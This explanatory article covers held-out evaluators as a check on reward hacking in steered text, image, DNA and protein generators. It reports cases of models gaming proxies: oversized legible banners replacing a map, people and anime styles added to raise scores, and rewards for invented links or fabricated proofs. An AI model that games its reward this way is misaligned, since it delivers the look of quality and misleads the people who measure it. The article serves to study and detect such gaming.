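# Held-out reward models as a check on proxy gaming in steered generative models

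## What is steering, and why is the optimised score not enough?

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new text, images, translations or molecules after training on a large collection of existing ones. Most generative models are partly random, so the same request (the prompt) yields a different output each time, some better than others. Steering means changing what the model produces so that an evaluator scores it higher. An evaluator is anything that scores an output, such as a program that checks an image for the requested objects, a metric for translation quality, or a language model set up to grade answers.

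The optimised score can rise without the outputs getting better. Researchers therefore often score the steered outputs again with an evaluator that was not used in the steering. The reliability of this second score depends on where evaluators come from, how steering uses them and what kinds of mistake they make.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, even when nobody could write down a rule for a good answer. Reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences or some other measure of quality, build on this ability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the usual recipe for text. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask raters to pick the better one. They then take a pretrained language model and add a small final layer that turns the model's internal representation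 of a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. Training adjusts the network so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher.

The Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons converts scores into predicted preferences. If one answer scores $a$ and the other scores $b$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{b-a})$. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

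The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave every prediction the same, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends that developers judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out of its training, its calibration (whether its 73% predictions come true about 73% of the time) and the behaviour of systems that use it. They should not read the raw score as an amount of quality.

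Reward models for images are often trained the same way, with pairs of pictures in place of pairs of answers. Many start from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists two widely used examples, HPSv2 and PickScore, whose developers fine-tuned CLIP on human preferences. A single score has to cover several qualities. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) names faithfulness to the prompt, correct objects, spatial layout and visual quality, and a picture can improve on one of these while getting worse on another.

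### Three ways of steering

The simplest way is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the generative model unchanged. For images, one can instead search over starting noise. A diffusion model, the dominant kind of image generator, begins with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. If the removal adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the picture, so one can look for a high-scoring picture by trying different starting noises. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran such searches in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, including a variant that tries the neighbours of one starting noise, moves to the best of them and repeats. These methods need only the evaluator's scores, not knowledge of its inner workings.

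Guidance changes the output while it is being generated. At each step, the sampler calculates the evaluator's gradient, the direction of change to the unfinished image that would raise the score fastest, and shifts the image slightly that way. Because guidance needs gradients as well as scores, the evaluator has to be differentiable, which most neural networks are but a program that counts correctly spelled words is not. The evaluator also has to score unfinished images, although it was usually trained only on finished ones. One remedy is to estimate the finished image and score that estimate. A more thorough version of guidance sends the gradient back through the whole sampling process to the starting noise. Ma and colleagues found that this version took a lot of time and memory, and that on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it had no significant advantage over their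 search method, which used only scores.

Fine-tuning changes the generative model's parameters, so it affects the output for every later prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly produces batches of outputs, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original one, because a model that drifts too far can produce nonsense. Reinforcement learning needs only scores, but a related family of methods uses the evaluator's gradient to update the image model's parameters, which requires a differentiable evaluator. Hong and colleagues mention a hypothesis from earlier work that these methods exploit an evaluator's weaknesses more readily because they can follow its gradients.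 The hypothesis is plausible, though their own experiments show that reinforcement learning with scores alone can exploit those weaknesses too.

### Goodhart's law and the overrated winner

Whichever method developers choose, the evaluator's score is a proxy for the quality that people want. The problem with proxies predates machine learning. Charles Goodhart, an economist working on British monetary policy, observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces to a 1996 text by Keith Hoskin.

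*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates Goodhart's law with exams. An exam mark is a decent measure of understanding as long as students raise their marks by studying. If the incentive is strong enough, some will also cheat, which raises their marks without improving their understanding. Marks track understanding across the ordinary range of student behaviour, but pressure to raise them pushes behaviour outside that range. We should therefore expect a proxy to be helpful early in optimisation and misleading later.

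Part of the problem arises even when an evaluator's errors are random. If it scores some outputs too high and others too low by chance, the errors roughly cancel across all outputs, but not among the top-scoring ones. An output usually reaches the top of a list of a hundred partly because it is good and partly because the evaluator overrated it, while an underrated output seldom gets there. If all hundred outputs were equally good, the winner's entire lead would be error. A longer list makes this worse, since the largest error among a thousand outputs tends to exceed the largest among a hundred. The highest score therefore deserves the most suspicion, even if the evaluator is right on average.

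Random errors in the evaluator's scores do only limited damage, provided that extreme ones are rare enough. They make the real gain smaller than the measured one, but a higher score still indicates a better output on average. Systematic errors can do more damage. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which the longer answer was always the better one. The model may have learned that longer is better without limit, in which case steering will lengthen answers well beyond anything in that data, to the point where extra length adds nothing or does harm. Steering pushes outputs towards high scores even where the evaluator had few training examples and its scores are mostly extrapolation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that an evaluator which reduces many qualities to one number must give the same score to very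 different outputs. A valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and if the fabricated one is easier to produce, nothing in the score steers the model towards the valid one.

With errors of this sort, true quality can rise at first and then fall while the proxy's score keeps climbing. Steering past that turning point is called overoptimisation. Researchers had often observed the effect before Gao and colleagues measured it carefully.

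The related term proxy gaming (also called reward hacking) means that the score rose because of the proxy's errors rather than better outputs. Usage varies, and Hong and colleagues reserve "reward hacking" for cases in which performance on the true objective gets worse. In the wider sense, gaming can occur while quality is still improving, if part of the rise in the score comes from the proxy's errors.

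Gaming is easy to see in an image generator that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined in *GDRO*. The generator had been fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for text that a character-recognition program could read. The lettering grew until it crowded out the rest of the picture, and in one case a giant banner replaced a map entirely. These images scored very well because the words were present and legible, and the reward took no account of anything else in the picture.

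### The held-out evaluator

Nobody could tell from the text-reading score that the map is missing, but a person would notice at a glance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly calls for held-out human judgments, among other tests, before anyone trusts a system with a high reward-model score. But human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues point out that reliable estimates take many labels, especially when the differences are small and researchers want to measure them at many points during steering. A second automatic evaluator costs far less.

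A held-out evaluator serves a similar purpose to a test set in machine learning. Before training a model, researchers split their data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which is kept out of training. A model that has merely memorised its training examples will do well on the training set and poorly on the test set, so comparing the two results exposes this fault, known as overfitting. With held-out evaluators, researchers steer using one evaluator, keep another's scores out of the steering, and read those scores only afterwards.

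Some designs train a second reward model for the check. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in half and trained one reward model on each half. They steered a language model with the first and used the second to see whether the improvement carried over. Other designs use existing evaluators. Ma and colleagues, for example, searched for starting noises with one image evaluator and reported scores from the evaluators not used in the search.

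A second evaluator is a sensible check because selection favours outputs that the proxy happens to overrate. If the second evaluator's errors are unrelated to the proxy's, selection does not favour outputs that the second evaluator overrates, so its errors still cancel on average across the selected outputs.

A second evaluator differs from a test set because it does not supply true answers. A test set records that a photograph does show a cat or that a patient did recover, while a second evaluator gives only another judgement, with errors of its own. Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimisation by what is being measured. In overfitting, training accuracy and test accuracy measure the same task on different data. In overoptimisation, the model really does get better at what the proxy rewards, and new prompts will not reveal the problem because the proxy was never quite the right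 measure. Gao and colleagues still connect the two, treating overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Fresh data help when the sample was too narrow, but not when the proxy rewards the wrong thing, and a different evaluator may reward the wrong thing too.

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned an image model with several different rewards and found physical absurdities under every one, such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets. They then assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that contained such a defect according to human annotators, and checked whether eight existing evaluators gave the clean image the higher score. With ties counted as half, accuracy ranged from 39% to 68%, where chance would give 50%. One of the eight, an object detector, gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs. If steering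 fills images with defects of this kind, the score from a held-out evaluator in that group may well not fall. The test was small and targeted a weakness they already suspected, so it doesn't establish how evaluators perform in general, but it does show that keeping an evaluator out of the steering doesn't guarantee that it can detect the resulting defects.

Unlike an accuracy of 80% on a test set, a rise of 0.4 in a held-out reward model's score has no plain meaning until someone decides what to compare it with, because the reward model learned only from comparisons between outputs.

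## How is a held-out check set up?

To set up a held-out check, researchers choose a second evaluator and decide what to compare its scores with. Two reward models may share training data, a pretrained network and raters, and anything they share can give them the same errors. The check can expose an error in the proxy only if the error comes from something the two evaluators do not share.

### What the two evaluators do not share

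The smallest difference between the steering model and the held-out model is the random seed, which fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. A developer can train the same network on the same data twice, steer with one copy and check with the other. This exposes errors that arose by chance in a single run, such as a high score for an odd phrase that only one copy rewards, but not anything both copies learned from the data, such as giving higher scores to longer answers. Some work on molecules uses three classifiers to separate the effect of the seed from that of the data.

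Training each evaluator on its own share of the data exposes more of the proxy's errors. Suppose answers with bulleted lists happened to win most of their comparisons in the proxy's half. The proxy will overrate lists, but the second evaluator probably won't, because the same chance pattern is unlikely in its half. The split can't reveal a bias that runs through the whole dataset, since both evaluators will learn it. How soon a split reveals a problem also depends on the dataset. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a test with pairs of preference models (reward models trained on comparisons), each fitted to a separate part of a dataset. Under best-of-n sampling, the two models' scores diverged at about four responses per prompt on SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with AI assistants, they diverged only with more responses per prompt.

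Two evaluators trained on separate data may still share a base model, the pretrained network that developers fine-tune into an evaluator. If that network represents a normal hand and a six-fingered hand in almost the same way, a few thousand preferences may not teach either evaluator to tell them apart. An evaluator built on a different base model can expose this failure. But many networks learn from overlapping internet data, so their errors may still coincide, and researchers have to measure how often they do. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, applied a strict rule when comparing ways of fine-tuning an image generator. If a method's training signal used a particular image encoder (a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers), they ignored results from that encoder or a close relative when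 judging the method.

The labels are another source of shared error. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Any reward model trained on those choices can learn to reward invented links, regardless of which half of the data it sees or which network it starts from. Labels from people who click the links would expose the error. The choice of raters can make a large difference, since Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. But new raters do not help with mistakes that people generally make, such as believing a fluent false claim without checking it.

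The most thorough change is to use a different kind of measurement. Passaro and colleagues point out that PickScore and ImageReward, another common reward model for images, cannot detect when a generator has begun to produce nearly the same picture every time, because they score each picture separately. They therefore generated 64 images per prompt and measured how much the images differed. In one setting of an existing fine-tuning method, this diversity measure fell from 0.302 to 0.163. An evaluator of single images could not have detected that drop, even with different data and a different base model. However, a different measurement may miss much of what people want, since a generator of varied but ugly pictures would score well on diversity.

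### Splitting preference data in half

Bai and colleagues wanted to know how far they could raise a language model's reward-model score before the score became unreliable. They split about 140,000 existing comparisons in half, training "train" preference models on one half to steer the language model and "test" preference models on the other to score the results. They chose this over having crowdworkers compare saved versions of the model, which would have been more rigorous but slower and more expensive.

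They did this at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, language models of all seven sizes learned from the same 52-billion-parameter train model. In another set, each language model learned from a train model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes then scored every language model, which gave 49 pairings in each set.

The train and test scores stayed close early in training, but after about 150,000 training samples the train model gave a higher average score. Language models steered by small preference models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. Bai and colleagues concluded that preference models become less reliable as scores rise, and that larger ones are more robust.

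They also called the experiments "not conclusive", because the train and test models might fail in the same way. The worry was reasonable, since both halves came from the same pool of crowdworkers and every preference model went through the same three stages of training: ordinary text, then comparisons drawn from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then the human comparisons. Only the data in the last stage differed. The early agreement is evidence that the gains did not depend on quirks of one half, but it is not evidence against a fault like the invented links, which a model would have learned from either half. A test preference model can also be wrong, unlike the gold reward model in a simulated experiment, which is correct by definition. The runs also capped answers at 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, which left little room to raise scores by changing the length of answers.

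### Splitting DNA data by chromosome

Biologists face the same problem when they design DNA. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (2024) describes a method for steering a generative model towards sequences with high enhancer activity in a human liver cell line. The data consist of about 700,000 sequences, each 200 letters long, with laboratory measurements of their activity. The researchers trained two reward models, called oracles in the field, each on the enhancers from half of the 23 human chromosomes. Splitting by chromosome is standard and keeps neighbouring stretches of DNA in the same half.

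Both oracles were good predictors by ordinary standards. Their predictions correlated with the measurements at about 0.94 on their own half of the data and 0.85 to 0.87 on the other. One oracle supplied the gradients for fine-tuning and the other scored the results. The researchers added a classifier trained on a different laboratory measurement, chromatin accessibility, which records whether the cell's packaging leaves a stretch of DNA open, as active enhancers should be. They also compared how often each three-letter combination appeared in the designs and in the most active natural sequences.

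| Source of the sequences | Held-out oracle (median) | Classified as open | Correlation with active natural sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.061 |
| Classifier guidance | 3.30 | 0.0% | −0.065 |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.887 |
| Fine-tuning without a KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.307 |

Fine-tuning without the penalty scored highest on the held-out oracle, but the version with the penalty did better on the accessibility classifier and in the comparison with natural sequences. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* attributes the extra oracle score to overoptimisation that the split failed to catch, because different chromosomes contain many similar regions. That is plausible, but both oracles also started from the weights of Enformer, a pretrained network for DNA. This could also explain the extra score, and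 the design cannot separate the two explanations. With classifier guidance, which steers during sampling, the held-out oracle's score rose from 0.17 to 3.30, but the accessibility classifier labelled none of the sequences open.

The accessibility classifier is also a learned model, and it does not establish which sequences would work. Another setting of the same fine-tuning method scored higher than the main one on both the oracle (6.17) and the classifier (95.9%), yet its sequences had a correlation of only 0.569 with active natural sequences. The paper leaves laboratory tests of the designs to future work.

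For proteins, the same researchers split the data differently. The task was to find an amino acid sequence that is stable and folds into a given shape. They trained the proxy on 311 proteins and the evaluation oracle on the full dataset, which included those 311 and the proteins reserved for testing. The evaluation oracle had therefore learned from measurements of the test proteins, on which the proxy was much weaker. Scoring with the evaluation oracle removed most of the proxy's exaggeration. Dropping the KL penalty raised the median predicted stability from 0.702 to 0.833 on the proxy, but only from 1.095 to 1.108 on the evaluation oracle.

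A separate protein-folding program predicted that only 34% of the sequences generated without the penalty would fold to within 2 ångströms of the target shape, compared with 92% of those generated with it. The stability oracle used for evaluation did not detect this problem because, although it was more accurate than the proxy, it did not assess the fold.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

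Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so researchers must choose one before comparing two evaluators. Bai and colleagues scored several thousand held-out samples with each preference model and subtracted that model's average. The unsteered model's average score on the same prompts is often a more convenient zero, because a positive number then means that steering raised the score.

The proxy and the held-out evaluator can also use different units. Suppose that during steering the proxy's average score rises from 2.0 to 3.5 and the held-out evaluator's rises from −1.0 to −0.4, for gains of 1.5 and 0.6. If the scores of unsteered outputs have a standard deviation of 1.0 on the proxy and 0.5 on the held-out evaluator, the gains are 1.5 and 1.2 standard deviations, so most of the original gap was due to the difference in units.

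Scores from well-calibrated Bradley–Terry models already share a unit, because a one-point lead predicts the same probability of being preferred under each model. But steering pushes outputs toward high scores, where Bai and colleagues found that their preference models were less well calibrated. They also found that larger test models showed steeper gains than smaller ones for the same language models. For the same answers, a small test model would therefore have shown a wider gap from the 52-billion-parameter train model.

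### Prompts and steering strength

To guard against overfitting, researchers normally evaluate a fine-tuned model on prompts it wasn't trained on. It is less obvious how much those prompts should differ from the training prompts. Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned image generators to render legible text, then measured diversity both on held-out prompts of the same kind and on DrawBench, a general prompt set. With one setting of the existing method, diversity fell by half on the text prompts (0.258 to 0.128) but by only about a tenth on DrawBench (0.274 to 0.245), so testing on DrawBench alone would have missed most of the loss.

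The prompts should also resemble actual use. On held-out prompts, a preference model used by Bai and colleagues predicted much more improvement than crowdworkers found in live conversations. A significant part of the excess disappeared when the same model was applied to the crowdworkers' conversations, so that part came from the change of setting rather than a fault in the model. Other models had written the earlier turns of each conversation in the held-out prompts, whereas the models being compared wrote them in the live tests.

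A held-out check needs scores from several saved versions of the model, or several values of n, because a single steering strength can mislead in either direction. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that PickScore, which was not used to steer the image generator, at first rose with the proxy and later stalled or declined. Someone who checked PickScore only early in that run would have seen no problem, and someone who checked it only at the end would not have known that moderate steering had helped.

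### Comparing methods at equal strength

In a comparison of methods, the one that steers least will often appear least prone to proxy gaming because it has had less opportunity to exploit the proxy. Equal training time does not solve this, since some methods raise the proxy score faster than others. Researchers can instead compare methods at the same KL divergence or the same proxy score.

Matching methods by KL divergence shows what each one gains for a given departure from the original model. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, so plotting reward against that square root gives a nearly straight line and makes a later bend easy to see. Best-of-n can go on the same axis. They put best-of-64 at about 4.2 nats, the natural logarithm of 64, while the tighter formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ gives about 3.2. For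 diffusion models, the KL divergence between the finished images is too hard to calculate exactly, which is a good reason to match on the proxy score instead.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, did this in a test of SGPO, their method for fine-tuning image generators with different training signals early, midway and late in the removal of noise. They trained SGPO and six other methods until an aesthetic score, a learned rating of how attractive a picture is, came close to 6.0. They then read 12 other metrics, covering preference, fidelity, diversity and richness of detail. SGPO came first or second on all 12. The three preference metrics show how to read such a comparison:

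| Model | Aesthetic score (proxy) | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 |
| D3PO | 5.970 | 21.10 | 0.829 | 0.276 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.261 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 |

The seven methods were only loosely matched on the proxy, finishing between 5.959 and 6.072 from a starting point of 5.514. TDPO raised the proxy by nearly a quarter more than SGPO did, which may explain some of its poor showing on ImageReward. The comparison with D3PO is fairer, because its aesthetic score was within 0.003 of SGPO's, and SGPO still did better on all three held-out metrics. SGPO had the second-highest HPSv2 score of the seven methods, but all seven scored below the unsteered model, so SGPO's rank reflects a smaller loss.

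One of the 12 metrics, the CLIP score, was not strictly held out, because SGPO's training signal includes a CLIP-type similarity measure. PickScore and HPSv2 are also derived from CLIP and may share some of its errors. In a user study by Yan and colleagues, people tended to prefer SGPO's pictures, but those pictures came from runs that used different base models and PickScore as the proxy, so the study does not directly confirm the comparison at an aesthetic score of 6.0.

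Passaro and colleagues matched proxy scores more closely. They trained every setting of their own method and of its main rival with three random seeds, took the first saved version from each run to reach a fixed proxy score, and excluded any setting that failed to reach it on all three. They treated two settings as tied if their averages differed by no more than the larger standard deviation. The match still depends on how often each run saves a version. One of the other methods jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 between consecutive saved versions, so they had to evaluate it at 0.94 although the target was 0.95.

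Wang and colleagues observe that equal proxy scores do not imply equal quality, so the other metrics are worth reading. They propose a corrected score that combines the proxy with a second evaluator, UnifiedReward. A single score makes ranking easier, but it doesn't show which evaluator's score changed, so readers also need the separate scores.

### What a paper should report

For readers to interpret a held-out score, a paper should state:

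- what the held-out evaluator shares with the proxy, including training data, base model, source of labels and kind of measurement, and whether any part of it also entered the steering;
- how accurately each evaluator predicts real labels or measurements on data it has not seen;
- both evaluators' average scores for the unsteered model on the same prompts, and the spread of those scores;
- where the evaluation prompts came from and whether the steering used them;
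- both scores at several steering strengths;
- the proxy score or KL divergence at which it compares methods, and how closely they match;
- how much the results vary between repeated runs;
- whether anyone used the held-out score to choose a setting or decide when to stop.

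## What do held-out scores show as steering gets stronger?

Under moderate steering, the held-out score often rises with the proxy score, but under stronger steering it tends to level off or fall, often while the proxy score is still rising. The most precise measurements of this pattern come from simulations that treat one reward model's scores as the ground truth. Experiments with image generators show a similar pattern, but in some of them one held-out measure starts to fall while another does not.

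### A simulation with a known truth

To avoid the cost of human ratings, Gao and colleagues simulated the raters with a gold reward model, whose scores they defined as true quality. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, kept 10% for validation, and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then steered a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, with best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as the steering got stronger.

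They measured steering strength by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone, by the formula used earlier for best-of-64:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see why, let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that the proxy scores below a given answer. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that answer by $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ draws must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, $\log n + (n-1)\log u$, over the selected answers. The average of $\log u$ over those answers is $-1/n$, so the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

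Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores. For best-of-n, the gain over the unsteered model was

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it was

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early benefit of steering, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the losses build up. Both can vary with the proxy's size and training data. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

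As an illustration, with invented coefficients, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | n | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Here the best of 22,000 answers is no better than the best of six by the gold score, although the proxy scores it higher. The gold score also declines slowly as n grows, so a comparison of best-of-100 with best-of-200 would show almost no change in it.

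The gain in the reinforcement-learning formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance. The formula can't be right for very light steering because its slope at zero is infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Its coefficients also have different meanings from those in the best-of-n formula, so the two formulas' $\beta$ values can't be compared directly.

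Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula when they had seen data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then accurately predicted gold scores from new runs up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is a harder test than fitting existing data, because flexible formulas can fit almost any hump-shaped curve after the fact. Gao and colleagues found no comparable formula for the proxy's own score. It seemed to grow roughly in proportion to $d$, but a straight line extrapolated badly. Developers therefore can't calculate from the proxy's curve alone how much of the gain is real.

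### What moves the peak

Better proxies allowed more steering. As the proxy grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly and the gold score reached a higher peak. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve it.

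Gao and colleagues found similar proxy gaming in steered language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from steering, but gold scores for both models peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. They tested only these two sizes, so a trend could still appear over a wider range.

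Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for its gold score to peak and then fall. KL divergence is therefore a good measure of steering strength within one method but a poor one for comparing the two. The methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and later reached a higher peak gold score.

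In these runs, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy's score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so it affected true quality much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. In the DNA experiments, fine-tuning with a penalty did better on several independent measures, which suggests that the finding doesn't hold everywhere.

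Developers can also retrain the proxy on fresh labels as steering proceeds. The fitted reinforcement-learning formula predicts that k rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score, assuming for simplicity that the coefficients stay constant and each round covers an equal share of the distance. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

They suggest that two kinds of error explain the two coefficients. Random error makes any selected answer look better than it is, which lowers $\alpha$ relative to the slope of the proxy's score. $\beta$ mostly reflects the proxy's failures on answers unlike its training data. Larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$, which fits this interpretation because they presumably extrapolate better, but the experiments did not isolate either kind of error.

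### How much preference data supports how much steering

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the height of the peak. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

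The argument treats steering as a selection problem. Suppose the true rewards of all possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Capping the KL divergence at $K$ limits how strongly the steered model can favour good answers, so even with perfect knowledge its gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest. The steered model can do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those covered. Since the largest of many normally distributed values grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number, this second limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, and the gain can't exceed the smaller of the two.

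Developers should therefore let K grow in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Less steering leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and steering beyond this level can't raise the ceiling. Gains from more data also come very slowly. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

The new formula describes how the best result depends on data. It does not explain why results decline under stronger steering, so it does not replace the $\beta$ term in the older formulas. In the theoretical construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate from the comparisons, so steering harder against it stops helping but does no harm on average. A decline requires a worse proxy, such as one that extrapolates wrongly from its training data.

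To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy, trained on error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The larger proxies supported the square root more clearly. When inconsistency in the simulated raters changed about a third of the labels, the fit weakened to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy marginally better. The data rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but are weaker evidence for the exact formula.

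Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the datasets grew by adding prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may have come from the greater variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted existing answers to imitate reinforcement learning instead of training a language model, and they leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

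A more basic limitation of both simulations is that the gold model is right by definition, whereas a real held-out evaluator can be wrong. If the gold model gives undeserved points for length, longer answers count as better within the simulation, and a proxy that copies this preference has made no mistake. In practice, the preference would be an error in both evaluators, and neither score would reveal it. Gao and colleagues similarly note that a proxy can fail to match its labels and that the labels can fail to match what people want, but their simulation includes only the first failure.

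They also caution that reward models may be substantially correlated. Their gold model and proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, so the proxies may have agreed with the gold model more than they would have agreed with people. If so, true quality could peak earlier than in the simulated curves. Aouad and colleagues reduced this concern by using a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family, though all of these models still learned from large collections of text. The simulations show that a perfect evaluator would detect overoptimisation, but not how well an imperfect one would detect it.

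### Image generators and their held-out judges

The held-out evaluators in experiments on image generators have errors of their own. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* built a reward model, DiNa-LRM, from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons. DiNa-LRM was then the proxy used to steer the same generator, with PickScore as the held-out evaluator.

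In a short run of 150 steps using the proxy's gradient, both scores rose together. In longer runs with reinforcement learning, PickScore later stalled or declined. The proxy began to fluctuate or reached a plateau in those runs, rather than climbing smoothly as it did in the language simulations. Someone looking only at the two curves might have concluded that the generator had simply run out of room to improve.

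By step 780, the generator was adding people to images whose prompts had not asked for any, because the proxy tended to score images with people higher. The generator also drifted towards an anime style when the prompt did not specify a style. PickScore stopped improving in the same long runs, but the study does not establish whether these changes caused this.

PickScore, the held-out evaluator, was slightly less accurate than the proxy, DiNa-LRM, on ordinary images. Across four collections of human comparisons, PickScore chose the image people preferred 69.5% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for DiNa-LRM. The developers overstate PickScore's authority by calling it the "golden" metric. It may still have been a useful check, because even a less accurate evaluator can expose outputs that the proxy overrates if it makes different errors.

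Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, used much stronger judges. They built a reward model, DiT-Reward, from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and trained it on the same mixture of preference data as HPSv3, a reward model built on a vision-language model (a network that processes both images and text). They then steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with each reward model, using the same training settings. Every 60 steps, the general-purpose models GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash judged images for 2,048 prompts. On a scale of 1 to 10, they scored prompt alignment, visual quality, realism and richness of detail, and gave a separate overall score.

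Over the run, DiT-Reward's score for its own generator rose from −0.94 to 5.06. It was still rising after the judges' scores had peaked. The following overall scores average 18 checkpoints, from step 60 to step 1080:

| Judge | Unsteered generator | Steered with HPSv3 | Steered with DiT-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.53 | 6.61 | 7.02 |

Both judges, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, scored images steered with DiT-Reward above those steered with HPSv3 at every checkpoint. On average, GPT-5 scored the HPSv3-steered images below the unsteered generator's, while Gemini-3-Flash scored them slightly above. These averages combine early and late checkpoints, so they do not show how high the scores peaked, but they show that the apparent benefit of steering can depend on the judge.

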